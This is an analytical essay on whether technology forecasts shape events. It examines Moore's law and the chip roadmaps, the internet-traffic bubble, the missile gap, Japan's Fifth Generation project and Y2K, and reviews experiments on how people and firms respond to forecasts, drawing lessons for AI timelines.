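The dates in the roadmaps support part of his account. The table below compares two plans reproduced by Spencer and Seidel with the dates Kyu gives for microprocessors, the chips that run programs. Feature size is the width, in thousandths of a millimetre, of the smallest detail manufacturers can print. The comparison is rough because both plans were for memory chips.

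| Feature size | MicroTech 2000 plan (1991) | National roadmap (1994) | Microprocessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 1993 | 1995 | March 1995 |
| 0.25 | 1996 | 1998 | January 1998 |
| 0.18 | 1998 | 2001 | October 1999 |
| 0.13 (0.12 in the 1991 plan) | 2000 | 2004 | July 2001 |
| 0.10 (0.09 achieved) | – | 2007 | May 2004 |
| 0.07 (0.065 achieved) | – | 2010 | January 2006 |

Manufacturers kept to the 1994 roadmap for the first two generations, then moved increasingly ahead of it. By 2001 they were closer to the 1991 plan, whose economics the industry had doubted. But the 1994 roadmap also called for components per chip to quadruple every three years, and Kyu finds that they only doubled every two years. Over 15 years, components per chip would grow by a factor of about 180 at that rate, compared with about 1,000 at the roadmap's rate. If the roadmap influenced the industry, it was a self-influencing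 forecast but not a self-fulfilling one, because companies beat one of its main targets and missed another.

### A prophecy, a tool or a trend

Historians and engineers have explained the law's success in different ways. The Computer History Museum's *1965* calls Moore's prediction a self-fulfilling prophecy that challenged engineers to deliver the breakthroughs it required. Lécuyer, drawing on Moore's papers and interviews with people in the industry, describes the law as a tool that Moore designed to drive innovation, sell Fairchild's and Intel's chips and outcompete other firms. On this view, Moore and his successors managed the roadmaps skilfully, which helped Intel dominate the industry until the mid-2010s.

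According to the third explanation, Moore merely described a trend that had technical and economic causes. In 1974 Robert Dennard of IBM worked out that if engineers divide all of a transistor's dimensions and its voltage by 1.4, twice as many transistors fit in the same area. Each one switches 1.4 times as fast, and the heat from each square millimetre stays the same. The cost of processing a given area of silicon rose only slowly, so each generation roughly halved the cost of a transistor. Companies therefore had a strong financial reason to keep shrinking transistors, whether or not anyone had published a forecast.

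Dennard's rules give the size of the gain from each step but not the time between steps. Halving the cost of a transistor every three years reduces it by 21% a year, while halving it every two years reduces it by almost 30%. The trend therefore best explains why chips kept improving, but a schedule could still have affected how fast they improved.

The years before the industry had a schedule offer a test of the explanations. The doubling from 1965 to 1975 came close to Moore's forecast, yet Moore writes that the industry did not analyse its pace explicitly at first and only later tried to continue it. He also said in an interview that he didn't think anyone was planning their business around his 1975 forecast. If so, publication had little to do with the law's first and most famous success. Comparing chips with other technologies that improved as steadily without a published schedule would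 also help, but the chip industry's own first two decades suggest that steady exponential progress did not need a roadmap.

A second test is whether the pace changed when the roadmaps arrived. In the mid-1990s, shortly after the first national roadmap, new generations began to appear every two years instead of every three. Flamm, who has consulted for SEMATECH, writes that explicit coordination "apparently succeeded" in raising the pace for more than a decade.

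The timing fits, but Flamm's evidence gives reasons for caution. The roadmaps' editors first dated the change to 1995 and, after 2004, to 1998, though Flamm thinks the earlier date more likely. Intel also had a separate reason to speed up. It had left the memory business in 1985, and by 1991 its manufacturing was three years behind that of the memory makers. It adopted a two-year cycle to catch up, which it did in 1997. The 1992 and 1994 roadmaps also both scheduled a new generation every three years, so a critic might argue that companies that moved to two years were not simply following them.

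Even so, if the roadmaps had caused the whole change, they would have cut the time for six generations from 18 years to 12. The real effect was smaller if Intel would have sped up anyway, and larger if progress would otherwise have fallen below the old pace, as the organisers of the 1994 roadmap feared. Even a fraction of that six-year gain would be substantial for a planning exercise.

Kyu studied whether the roadmaps affected the industry and concludes that cause and effect remain "difficult to demonstrate". The roadmaps did not assign the research to anyone or fund it. Kyu's evidence that they mattered is indirect: leading experts kept giving their time to them, and companies and governments used them to plan research. Spencer and Seidel likewise report that the US government used the roadmap to help set its funding priorities. But companies with the same information did not get the same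 results. Japan's share of the market fell almost continuously for 30 years, even though its companies helped write the international editions.

Kyu's best example of a possible benefit concerns the area a memory chip uses to store one bit. In 2001 the roadmap's contributors set a target of 0.0041 square micrometres for 2013, and marked it red because nobody knew how to achieve it. Researchers started looking for alternatives early, found a radically different transistor structure by 2007, and had it in production by 2013. The 2013 edition gave a figure of 0.0047, so the target set 12 years earlier was only about 13% too small. The contributors had revised it several times, and their 2011 figure for 2013, 0.0031, was much further off. The early warning may have helped researchers finish in time, but they might also have foreseen the problem from Dennard's rules alone.

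A third test is how far people changed the law to fit events. Moore's law has meant a doubling every year, every two years and, in much of the press, every 18 months. Over ten years, these rates produce about 1,000-fold, 32-fold and 100-fold growth, respectively. The quantity being measured changed too, from the number of components per chip that minimized the cost of each one to the capacity of memory chips and the speed of processors. Intel's *Moore's Law* now describes extending the law to a trillion transistors in a package, which can hold several chips, and the company expects to maintain it for another decade or longer. As Lécuyer argues, people who keep adjusting a forecast can use it to motivate engineers and reassure customers. But those adjustments make its long record of accuracy weak evidence that the original forecast caused any of the progress.

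Processor speeds stopped rising quickly around 2004, because faster switching produced more heat than chips could shed without expensive cooling. Flamm found that the performance of Intel's desktop processors on standard programs that work with whole numbers grew by about 58% a year from 1995 to 2000, 33% from 2000 to 2004 and 17% from 2005 to 2016. The industry's roadmaps were in full operation during the first slowdown and did not prevent it.

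Transistors continued to shrink every two years until 2014. Intel had built this cycle into its marketing, yet its next generation was not due until late 2019 at the earliest. This second slowdown is harder to interpret because the roadmap was breaking down at the same time. The loss of coordination may have contributed to the slowdown, but rising costs could explain both the slowdown and the roadmap's breakdown. Kyu notes that the price of a factory doubled about every four years and reached $14 billion in 2015, so fewer companies could afford the most advanced ones.

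Chip makers also missed shared dates, even when a respected insider had published them. In 2005 Intel expected the industry to adopt 450-millimetre silicon wafers, the discs that manufacturers cut chips from, with the chip generation that Intel eventually launched in 2012. Nobody had introduced them by 2020. Moore had made a far bolder forecast in 1975, when he extended the past growth of wafers to a diameter of 57 inches in 2000. His colleagues at Intel later mocked the forecast with a doctored photograph. The largest wafers in use today are about 12 inches across.

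Judging by these tests, the trend is the better explanation for the law's first two decades and its eventual slowdown. In between, coordination probably increased the pace by an unknown amount, and Intel had the means and motive to encourage that coordination.

### What carries over to AI

AI developers depend on other companies much as Intel did. A laboratory that wants to train a much larger model in 2028 needs chips, buildings and electricity ready by then, and the suppliers of these must commit money years earlier. If a well-known insider persuades all the suppliers to prepare for the same year, the laboratory may get its computing power sooner. Companies in the AI industry also fear being late, as chipmakers did.

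Like Dennard's rules, the scaling laws give the size of a gain but not its date, so expectations can affect when the gain comes even if the technical trend is real.

Forecasts of AGI itself resemble Moore's law less closely. An equipment maker can design a machine to print details 130 nanometres wide, and a customer can check whether it does. "Human-level" is too vague to build to or test against in this way, especially when Amodei and Hassabis are forecasting different things. An AI timeline is therefore more likely to help companies coordinate spending on data centres than the research that might still be missing.

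Competing AI laboratories have no joint roadmap like the chip industry's, in which hundreds of experts listed the unsolved problems and published revised dates every other year. An executive who names a year for AGI need not say which steps have known solutions and which don't. Chip makers could also sell each generation and correct their plans before starting the next, whereas a forecast of AGI may guide years of investment before anyone can tell whether it was right.

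Governments may also react differently to AI forecasts. The US government responded to the chip industry's plans mainly by funding research, which served the same goals as the companies' own spending, whereas AI timelines can also prompt regulation.

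## Other technology forecasts that changed events without coming true

Moore's law was accurate enough that people credit the forecast with some of the progress in chips. Other forecasts have moved large sums of money and then turned out badly wrong. These cases help separate a forecast's effect on what people do from the effect of their actions on the outcome, which are hard to tell apart in the history of chips.

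### Internet traffic that doubled every 100 days

In 1997 Michael O'Dell, chief scientist of the internet carrier UUNET, estimated that network traffic was doubling every 100 days and said that demand would "far outstrip supply for the foreseeable future". UUNET, owned by the telephone company WorldCom, ran one of the largest internet backbones, the long-distance lines that join smaller networks. In *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*, a 2002 Wall Street Journal investigation, Dreazen found O'Dell's estimate in a white paper by another company, Inktomi, and then in government reports.

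The U.S. Department of Commerce's *The Emerging Digital Economy*, published in April 1998, gives the figure twice. It credits UUNET for one mention and, according to TaoSecurity's *Words Matter* (2003), cites a telephone interview with someone at the market-research firm J.D. Power for the other. Dreazen concluded that WorldCom was the only source, though a reader could easily have thought that two independent sources agreed.

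Traffic that doubles every 100 days grows about 2,000-fold in three years, compared with eightfold if it doubles once a year. In *Growth of the Internet*, Coffman and Odlyzko (2001) estimated that American backbones carried 2,500 to 4,000 terabytes in December 1997 and 20,000 to 35,000 in December 2000, about an eightfold increase.

The claim had once been nearly true. Monthly traffic rose from about 16 terabytes in December 1994 to about 1,500 two years later, doubling every 112 days on average. Growth then slowed, but people kept quoting the old rate. In September 2000, UUNET's chief operating officer, Kevin Boyne, told the Washington Post that internet usage had doubled every three months for the past five years. Simple arithmetic would have exposed the mistake. Coffman and Odlyzko calculated that six years of such growth would have given every American user about five million bits per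 second, day and night, when most people used modems that could carry at most 28,000.

O'Dell and his UUNET colleague John Sidgmore may have been describing the capacity of UUNET's own network rather than traffic. Odlyzko (2010) said on a mailing list for network engineers that this was mostly the case from 1997 to 2001. At a 1998 conference the engineer Bob Lucky asked Sidgmore about traffic, and Sidgmore answered about capacity, apparently without either man noticing. According to a list of records that Coluccio (2010) quoted in the same discussion, O'Dell wrote in late 2000 that traffic was doubling each year while capacity grew eightfold. Dreazen's sources, however, said that UUNET routinely counted capacity as traffic. Santa Clara University's *worldcom case study update* describes a spreadsheet in which a WorldCom planner had modelled best-case traffic.

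When carriers believed the claim, they added capacity for the traffic they expected. Anyone who mistook capacity for traffic could then take the new capacity as further evidence for the claim.

WorldCom and its competitors had an obvious interest in a figure that made their networks look scarce and valuable. Odlyzko recalls in *Internet growth* that James Crowe, the head of Level 3 Communications, cited the doubling to financial analysts in 2000 as proof that fibre supply could not meet demand within the next few years. Investment banks earned fees from raising the money. In April 1998 Jack Grubman, an analyst at the investment bank Salomon Smith Barney, recommended Level 3 on the grounds that customers would use however much bandwidth was available.

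More than a dozen companies built expensive networks. Odlyzko estimates in *What caused the telecom crash* that the industry increased its miles of long-distance fibre fivefold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, while better equipment let each fibre carry about 100 times as much. Potential capacity therefore grew about 500-fold, while total demand grew about fourfold. Internet traffic grew faster than that, but most of the demand had come from telephone calls and private company lines, which grew more slowly. Dreazen reports that by 2002 carriers were using 2.7% of the fibre installed in the United States. Bandwidth prices had fallen by an average of 65% in each of the previous two years, and most of the long-haul data carriers had filed for bankruptcy.

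So the claim had a large effect on investment and very little on traffic. When Britain's academic network doubled its transatlantic capacity in 1998, traffic rose by less than a third. The Swiss academic network tripled the capacity of its congested link to the United States that December, but traffic growth sped up only briefly. Its traffic grew at a steady 88% a year from 1996 to early 2001, regardless of added capacity. The main exception is 1997, when growth slowed partly because equipment and lines were in short supply. Faster investment then might have kept traffic growing quickly for longer.

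AI developers have one advantage, because according to the scaling laws extra computing power directly improves their models. But customers' willingness to pay is more like internet traffic, and much of the current borrowing for AI will have to be repaid with customers' money.

The traffic claim probably enlarged a boom that had other origins, though nobody has worked out by how much. The analyst Scott Cleland told PBS that it was "the single number behind the Internet bubble". Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003) argue in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* that the boom and crash make sense only in the context of changes in technology and regulation, and Congress had opened local telephone markets to competition in 1996. By Odlyzko's figures, better equipment could have raised capacity 25 times as much as demand even if nobody had laid any new fibre. But that equipment was funded partly because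 people believed in explosive traffic growth, so the two causes are not independent.

Accurate figures were public well before most of the money was lost. In October 1998, Coffman and Odlyzko's *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* put growth at about 100% a year. Many insiders also knew the claim was false. In 2010, Andrew Odlyzko's *off-topic* summarised network engineers' memories of the period. Newcomers at small companies tended to believe the claim because their own traffic really was exploding. Veterans at large carriers could see that it was false by the late 1990s, from the traffic they exchanged with UUNET and from talking to its suppliers, but they said nothing in public.

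Some kept quiet out of loyalty to their small profession. The carrier Genuity feared that if it reported slower growth, people would think it was losing customers to its rivals. Others found the claim useful inside their own companies, because nobody examined expansion plans closely when the internet was supposed to be growing very rapidly.

Odlyzko saw this at AT&T, where he worked. Managers of its internet service had been telling customers that internet traffic grew tenfold each year, and in late 2000 he persuaded them that it only doubled. This was good news, since AT&T's own traffic was growing fourfold and so its market share was doubling. But many people at the meeting seemed disappointed, because the claim that AT&T was losing market share had helped them get money from head office.

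An outsider who took the veterans' silence for agreement would have been badly misled. Likewise, when few people inside AI companies dispute a colleague's timeline, those who stay silent may not agree with it.

### The missile gap

In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union would soon have far more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than the United States. The Soviets had tested one in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, that October. John F. Kennedy, then a senator, was using the phrase "missile gap" by August 1958.

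The forecasts behind it came from National Intelligence Estimates, secret reports that the CIA and the intelligence branches of the armed services wrote together. The December 1957 estimate was that the Soviets could have 500 operational ICBMs sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961. The February 1960 estimate, which the State Department has since published, was 140 to 200 missiles on launchers in mid-1961.

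The agencies disagreed, and *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) records their separate forecasts from the previous year. The table compares these with the agencies' later conclusions in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) and a National Intelligence Estimate from 1963.

| Soviet ICBMs on launchers | Army and Navy forecast | CIA forecast | Air Force forecast | Later estimate of launchers |
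|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1961 | 50 | 150 | 200 | 10–25 (September 1961) |
| Mid-1963 | 200 | 400 | 700 | 105–120 (October 1963) |

Even the low figure for 1961 was somewhat too high. *Missile gap*, an encyclopedia article, puts the true number at four.

The forecasts ranked in line with each service's interests. The Air Force operated America's bombers and land-based missiles, so it stood to gain most from a large Soviet force, and it forecast the highest numbers. The Army and Navy competed with it for funding and forecast the lowest. Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, accuses the services of exploiting the scare to enlarge their budgets and singles out the Air Force's intelligence chief, Major General James Walsh, who predicted in November 1959 that the Soviets would have 640 missiles on launchers by mid-1963.

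But self-interest can't explain why every agency's forecast was too high. The Army and Navy had reason to play the threat down, yet their forecast for 1961 was still at least double the later estimate. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) gives a more persuasive reason for the shared error. The agencies could detect almost every Soviet test flight, so they knew a good deal about how the missile performed, but they had almost no evidence about how many the Soviets were building. They knew the Soviets could build large numbers, assumed they would want to, and decided that a lack of evidence for missile sites did not show that there were none. In a draft briefing from February 1961, an official admitted that they would have preferred to give no numbers, but that the threat was too important to leave them out.

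A reader who corrected only for the Air Force's self-interest, perhaps by averaging the services' estimates, would still have been wrong by a factor of at least five. AI forecasters face a similar gap in the evidence when they can measure what a model does in tests but must guess how quickly companies will build on that ability.

The estimates were secret, but they shaped the public debate. Robert McNamara, later Kennedy's defence secretary, said that Senator Stuart Symington, a former head of the Air Force, leaked the service's figures to Kennedy. In 1959 the columnist Joseph Alsop wrote that the Soviets might have 1,500 missiles by 1963, against 130 American ones. Kennedy campaigned on the gap and won the presidency in 1960. In March 1961 he asked Congress for more submarines carrying Polaris missiles and for twice the capacity to produce Minuteman ICBMs.

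That September the agencies cut their estimate to 10–25 launchers, after satellite photographs and other new intelligence showed how few there were. The American build-up continued, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minutemen. If the forecast had been the only reason for the build-up, the programme would probably have shrunk once the forecast was cut. That it didn't suggests either that the government wanted the missiles anyway and the gap was a convenient argument for them, or that a programme is hard to stop once factories and bases exist. The CIA's history says the estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it, and blames Soviet successes in missiles and space. An official wrote that account for the agency's director to use with a new administration, so the CIA had an interest in this conclusion. The public alarm about Sputnik does support it, though.

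The forecast for 1961 is unlikely to have defeated itself by prompting an American response that made the Soviets hold back. The agencies later concluded that the Soviets had decided in 1958 to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first missiles and concentrate on a better model, so the forecast of February 1960 was already wrong when the agencies made it. Later years are harder to judge. The National Intelligence Estimate that followed in 1960 warned that Soviet plans after 1961 would depend substantially on what the United States built, but when the Soviet programme stalled in 1962, American analysts thought the main reasons were technical.

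### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry invited foreign experts to Tokyo to hear about a ten-year plan for a fifth-generation computer. Earlier generations had used vacuum tubes, then transistors, then chips. The new computer would run many processors at once and draw logical conclusions from large stores of knowledge, and the planners hoped it would eventually understand speech, translate between languages and give expert advice. A research institute called ICOT opened in 1982 to build it.

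The ministry wanted to show that Japanese companies could lead in computing, after years of accusations that they copied American products. The loudest version of the forecast came from the United States, where the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in *The Fifth Generation* (1983) that Japan could take over the computer industry unless Americans responded. Feigenbaum had helped pioneer expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, and had co-founded companies that sold them. He was an insider, much as today's AI executives are, and he was calling for a national effort in his own field.

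Governments and companies responded. American computer and chip makers formed a joint research company, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation. In 1983 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over the next decade on AI and fast computers for military use. Britain started the Alvey Programme the same year, with £350 million from government and industry.

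Japan spent roughly $400 million on the project that had provoked all this. ICOT built working parallel machines and a programming language for them, but by the time the project finished in 1992, ordinary computers had become so fast and cheap that few people wanted specialised ones. ICOT was still far from building a machine that could converse or reason like an expert. Its director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, complained that outsiders had exaggerated its aims from the start. The American and British programmes produced useful research but didn't reach those goals either. Computers learned to translate and to understand speech decades later, mostly by methods that had little to do with ICOT's logic-based approach.

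The evidence that the forecast caused a reaction is stronger here than for the missile gap, at least in Britain. A British delegation attended the Tokyo conference, and soon after it returned, the government set up the committee that designed the Alvey Programme. The American case is less clear. DARPA already wanted to expand its computing research for military reasons, and the Japanese project gave it a good argument to put to Congress. Without that project, DARPA might have got less money, or the same money a little later.

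The race cost more than the project that started it and did not obviously bring the milestone forward, because nobody yet had a method that worked. Whether an AI race today speeds up progress must depend partly on whether present methods are enough, and LeCun and the leaders of the laboratories disagree about that.

### The year 2000 bug

Many old computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year to save memory. On January 1, 2000, they would read "00" as 1900 and might miscalculate pensions, reject valid bank cards or stop working. Engineers had known about the problem for years before the consultant Peter de Jager drew wider attention to it with his 1993 article "Doomsday 2000". By the late 1990s some forecasts were severe, and the economist Edward Yardeni put the chance of a global recession at 70%.

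Companies that sold repairs stood to profit from encouraging fears of Y2K computer failures, and engineers gained budgets and status. Governments and businesses then paid to have faulty dates found and corrected. The US Commerce Department estimated the American cost at about $100 billion, and estimates for the whole world were several times as much.

Very little went wrong. A hospital laboratory in Sheffield miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women, and the United States lost information from some of its spy satellites for a few days. There was no recession in January and no general failure of banks or power grids.

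Many of the engineers who did the Y2K repairs think the warning worked. Their best evidence is the thousands of systems they fixed after setting the clocks forward and seeing them fail, because they knew those systems would also have failed on the day. In their view, the forecast of disaster was self-defeating, and the public later mocked it only because people had acted on it.

Critics, among them the economist John Quiggin, note that Italy, Russia and South Korea started repairs late and spent far less on them than the United States or Britain. Many schools and small businesses everywhere also started late and spent little. All of them had few serious problems, and the critics argue that they should have suffered a catastrophe if repairs were what prevented one elsewhere.

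This comparison is the closest any of these histories comes to a no-influence baseline, but it is imperfect. Countries that spent little often depended less on computers. They also benefited from other people's spending, because they used software that American and European companies had already corrected. And they too had heard the warning, so a late and modest effort on their most important systems may have removed most of the danger.

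These objections weaken the critics' case, but they don't show that the most severe forecasts were right. Schools and small firms in rich countries relied on computers and often prepared badly, yet they coped, presumably because someone could fix a wrong date within a day or two of its appearing. Engineers found faults in their tests, but that doesn't show that the faults would have spread from one system to another and caused a recession. Most likely, the warning prevented many nuisances and perhaps some serious accidents, a worldwide disaster was never probable, and leaving many minor systems alone until they failed would have been cheaper.

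People may have the same argument about AI if governments impose strict tests and no disaster follows. Countries without such tests would be a poor comparison if they used models that developers had made safer to satisfy stricter governments.

### Which forecasts people remember

All four forecasts are famous because something dramatic followed, so they are a poor guide to how often forecasts change events, or by how much. A forecast that only brought an investment forward by three months, or that everybody ignored, would not cause bankruptcies for journalists to investigate.

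Coffman and Odlyzko mention a forecast that is now largely forgotten. The number of modems in the United States grew by about 60% a year from 1965 to 1970. Around 1970, forecasters expected growth to slow to 25–30% a year. It appears to have done so in the 1970s, and rates of about 30% seem to have lasted for most of the following two decades. Had the earlier rate continued, there would have been about 200 billion modems by 2000. These forecasters avoided the mistake people later made about the internet, which was to assume that rapid growth would continue.

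People are also more likely to remember forecasts that failed in an interesting way. According to Odlyzko's engineers, the claim about internet traffic pushed equipment makers and telephone companies to work faster in the mid-1990s, when it was still true. That influence may have been useful, but the crash has overshadowed it.

No one knows what would have happened without these forecasts. Carriers might have overbuilt anyway after the change in the law, and Kennedy might have ordered as many missiles because of Sputnik alone. Historians can narrow the possibilities by checking who acted when and what reasons they gave at the time, but they cannot rerun the 1990s without UUNET's forecast to compare the results. Researchers can make that kind of comparison for much smaller decisions, in experiments that show a forecast to some people and withhold it from others.

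## Experiments on how people and firms respond to forecasts

In these experiments, researchers randomly choose who sees a forecast, and use the people who don't see it to estimate how people would act without the influence of forecasts. For AI this estimate is imperfect, because almost everyone has already heard some predictions. The experiments can therefore measure the effect of one more forecast, but not the accumulated effect of years of forecasts.

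### Telling the public when AI will take jobs

The political scientists Anil Menon, of the University of California, Merced, and Baobao Zhang, of Syracuse University, ran the most direct test of how people respond to an AI timeline. In March 2024 they surveyed 2,440 American adults. Three groups read that, according to experts, "transformative AI" could take over many kinds of job, including programming, legal support, teaching and nursing. The text gave one group an arrival date of 2026, another 2030 and the third 2060. A fourth group read no timeline. Respondents then estimated when machines would take over their own job and other people's, rated their worry about losing their job, and gave their views on several policies.

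Menon and Zhang found that shorter timelines generally did not make people more concerned about job loss, according to the abstract of their article in The Journal of Politics, as given in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug* (2025). Shorter timelines also did not raise support for a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone), limits on automation or funding for retraining. When they pooled the three timeline groups and compared them with the fourth group, they found more concern about technological unemployment but no change in views on policy.

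UC Merced's news release *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that, when the dates were taken separately, only 2060 significantly raised worry about job loss. This is odd, since one would expect a danger two years away to alarm people more than one 36 years away. Menon and Zhang had drawn on construal level theory, in which people think about near events concretely and distant ones abstractly. That theory may be weak, since four tests of it across many laboratories gave it only limited support, as reported in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and Ask, 2026).

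Menon and Zhang suggest that respondents may have found 2060 more credible than 2026. If so, the public discounts early dates much as the basketball players discounted their coach's prediction, and an insider who names a very early year may worry people less than one who names a later year. But the experiment did not test credibility. Also, the effect was significant for 2060 and not for 2026, but that does not establish that the 2060 group worried more than the 2026 group.

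The groups were also fairly small, with about 610 people each if they were equal in size. On a yes-or-no question that divides opinion evenly, chance alone can easily produce a gap of five percentage points between two such groups. The results therefore make a large swing in opinion unlikely, but the experiment could have missed a shift of three or four points. The texts cited experts in general, and AI was much less capable in March 2024, so the same people might react differently today to a date forecast by the head of a leading laboratory.

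A larger experiment did change opinion on policy. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement by a fictitious politician about the economic effects of AI and automation, and others read nothing. Among those who read nothing, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

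Menon and Zhang could easily have missed effects as small as most of these. The two experiments also differ in content. Battiston and colleagues' statements gave no date, and each promised policies to match its predictions, so readers may have been agreeing with a politician's programme as much as reacting to a forecast.

Battiston and colleagues also invited respondents to sign a real petition on Change.org. Almost 43% said they would, but only about 3% did. The optimistic and balanced statements reduced people's stated willingness to sign by about three points, even though the balanced one had increased their support for government action. Surveys that measure only opinions can therefore be a poor guide to what people will do.

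In May and June 2024, Aoki, Park and colleagues told some full-time employees in the United States and Japan that generative AI could replace 14% of current jobs, and told others 47% (*Expecting job replacement by GenAI*, 2025). Respondents in both countries revised their own estimates of job replacement. In Japan, those who came to expect more replacement also became more willing to use AI at work, but in the United States they did not. The forecasts they read gave no year, because the original estimates had none. They also made a stronger claim than those estimates, which concerned jobs "exposed" to automation.

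At least two newer trials may add to this evidence, although their registry shows no results for either. Bottan and Preuss (2026), in *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, planned to show 1,500 people videos about how technology can replace workers or make them more productive, then ask about jobs, redistribution and AI regulation. They also planned to record whether people opted into training. Their videos teach economics and do not give AI timelines. Fossett (2026), in *Anticipating AI*, registered a trial that may be more relevant to forecasts. It studies beliefs about technological progress and decisions about learning, and is due to end in September 2026. Fossett is keeping the design private so that participants don't find out about it.

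### Forecasts that changed decisions

Experiments in other fields have followed people with decisions to make. One of the largest was part of a quarterly survey of Italian companies with at least 50 employees. From late 2012, the Bank of Italy told about two thirds of the firms the latest inflation rates for Italy and the euro area just before asking what inflation they expected. The other firms were not told these rates. About 1,000 firms took part each quarter, and they stayed in the same group until 2017.

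The firms in the larger group received a recent inflation statistic rather than a forecast, but it changed their own forecasts. *Inflation Expectations and Firm Decisions* (Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Ropele, 2018) found that when the reported rate was one percentage point higher, firms expected inflation a year ahead to be 0.57 points higher. Most of the effect of a single reading wore off within six months.

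Because the Bank chose the groups at random, Coibion and colleagues could estimate what firms do when they expect more inflation. For each extra percentage point of inflation they expected, firms reported price rises about 0.2 points larger after three months, though this difference soon disappeared. They employed 0.5% fewer people after six months and 1% fewer after a year. After a year, they were also using almost two percentage points more of their available credit lines. In the version published in The Quarterly Journal of Economics, Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Ropele (2020) add that firms reduced their capital, such as buildings and machinery.

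*Inflation Expectations and Corporate Borrowing Decisions* (Ropele, Gorodnichenko and Coibion, 2022) used more detailed loan data and found no change in firms' overall demand for loans, so the credit result does not mean that firms borrowed more in total. Firms moved from long-term loans to short-term ones, which carried higher interest rates.

The price result is a rare measurement of how strongly an expectation affects the outcome people expect. If every firm behaved this way, expecting inflation to be one percentage point higher would raise it by about a fifth of a point, and only briefly, so the expectation would be far from self-fulfilling. The estimate leaves out any further increases as firms respond to one another's prices, so the full effect on the economy could be larger.

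The response also varied with economic conditions. Firms that expected more inflation became gloomier about the Italian economy, which may explain why they cut jobs. But in the years when the central bank could not lower interest rates further, firms with higher expectations raised prices more and stopped cutting jobs. A response function measured in one period may therefore not hold in the next, which is a problem for anyone trying to correct AI timelines for their own influence.

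Election forecasts give voters a reason to stay at home if the result looks certain. In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) showed 4,151 Americans forecasts for an invented Senate race. Respondents who read that a candidate would get 55% of the vote expected the candidate to get 56.5%. Those who read the same forecast as an 87% chance of winning expected 64.6%. Yet about 93% of respondents said they would vote, whichever version they saw.

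Westwood and colleagues then made voting cost money. They gave 1,171 people $15 each and put them into teams for five rounds of a game. A vote cost $1 and improved the team's chances. Players gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost. Before each decision, players saw a forecast that the researchers had chosen at random. Turnout fell by 3.4 percentage points when the forecast chance of winning was 20 points away from even, and by 6.9 points when it was 40 points away. Forecasts of vote share had no detectable effect, so people's response to a forecast can depend on whether it is expressed as a chance of winning or as a vote share.

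The drop in voting was similar for teams that were ahead and teams that were behind. If both sides lose the same share of their voters, a forecast can lower turnout without changing the winner. Westwood and colleagues suspect that forecasts could still have affected the result in 2016, because the news outlets that gave them the most attention had liberal audiences and Hillary Clinton lost several states by about one point or less. However, they inferred this from a game and media data, and did not measure turnout among people who saw the forecasts.

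Evidence from real elections is mixed. In one field experiment that Westwood and colleagues review, people who answered a telephone call describing a closer race were more likely to vote. Postcard experiments, including *One in a Million* (Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues, 2017), found no effect on turnout, but the experimenters could not check whether anybody had read the cards. The largest effect comes from French overseas territories, where turnout was 12 points lower when people voted after the release of exit polls. Those voters had learned something close to the actual result, which is much more conclusive than a forecast.

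### Why firms and voters reacted when the public did not

The most likely explanation is that Menon and Zhang's respondents had no decision to make. Someone who reads that AI will take jobs in 2026 cannot pass a law about it, and loses nothing by ignoring the date. Italian managers, however, have to set prices, and players in the voting game have to decide whether to spend a dollar, so both can lose money if their expectations are wrong.

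Two experiments on AI support this. In *Automatability of Occupations, Workers’ Labor-Market Expectations, and Willingness to Train*, Lergetporer, Wedel and Werner (2023) told workers how easily machines could do their occupation. Those in the most exposed occupations became about five percentage points more willing to take further training, a choice they could make themselves. In *Belief Updating and AI Adoption*, Menkhoff gave randomly chosen German firms information about AI's productivity gains and its use in their industry. A year later, firms were more likely to have adopted AI if the person who read the information had a lot of authority over decisions. This is the best evidence that power matters, because it compares people within the same experiment. However, Menkhoff could not assign authority at random, and managers who have it may differ in other ways.

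People who have the power to act on a forecast don't always do so. Rostam-Afschar (2025) told German tax advisers, who employ staff, how much of their work machines could do. The advisers raised their estimates of the risk but did not change their hiring plans for the near future. They may have thought the risk too distant to affect this year's hiring, which is a sensible response to some forecasts. Battiston and colleagues changed the policy views of people who had no decision to make, so a lack of power better explains why people don't act on forecasts than why their opinions don't change.

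The studies also differ in the information they gave participants. The Bank of Italy gave firms a reliable official figure every quarter for years, while Menon and Zhang's respondents read a speculative text once. Nobody has shown the same AI timeline to people with and without a relevant decision to make, so it is unclear how much of the contrast comes from the audience and how much from the forecast.

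### Who has not taken part

No experiment has tested how investors, government ministers or rival laboratories respond to an insider's timeline, although these are the people most able to change the date. Such experiments are hard to run because only a handful of companies build frontier AI, too few to divide into large random groups. And when a chief executive gives a date in an interview, every competitor can hear it, so there is no comparison group that hasn't been exposed to the forecast.

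The closest test of racing involved ordinary businesses. Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2026) worked with 3,300 firms in twelve European Union countries and told half of them how many similar firms had invested in AI. Most had guessed too low, and they changed their expectations of what competitors would invest. These firms learned about investments that others had already made, whereas a laboratory that hears a rival predict AGI within two years has to judge whether the rival is right, exaggerating or trying to discourage competition.

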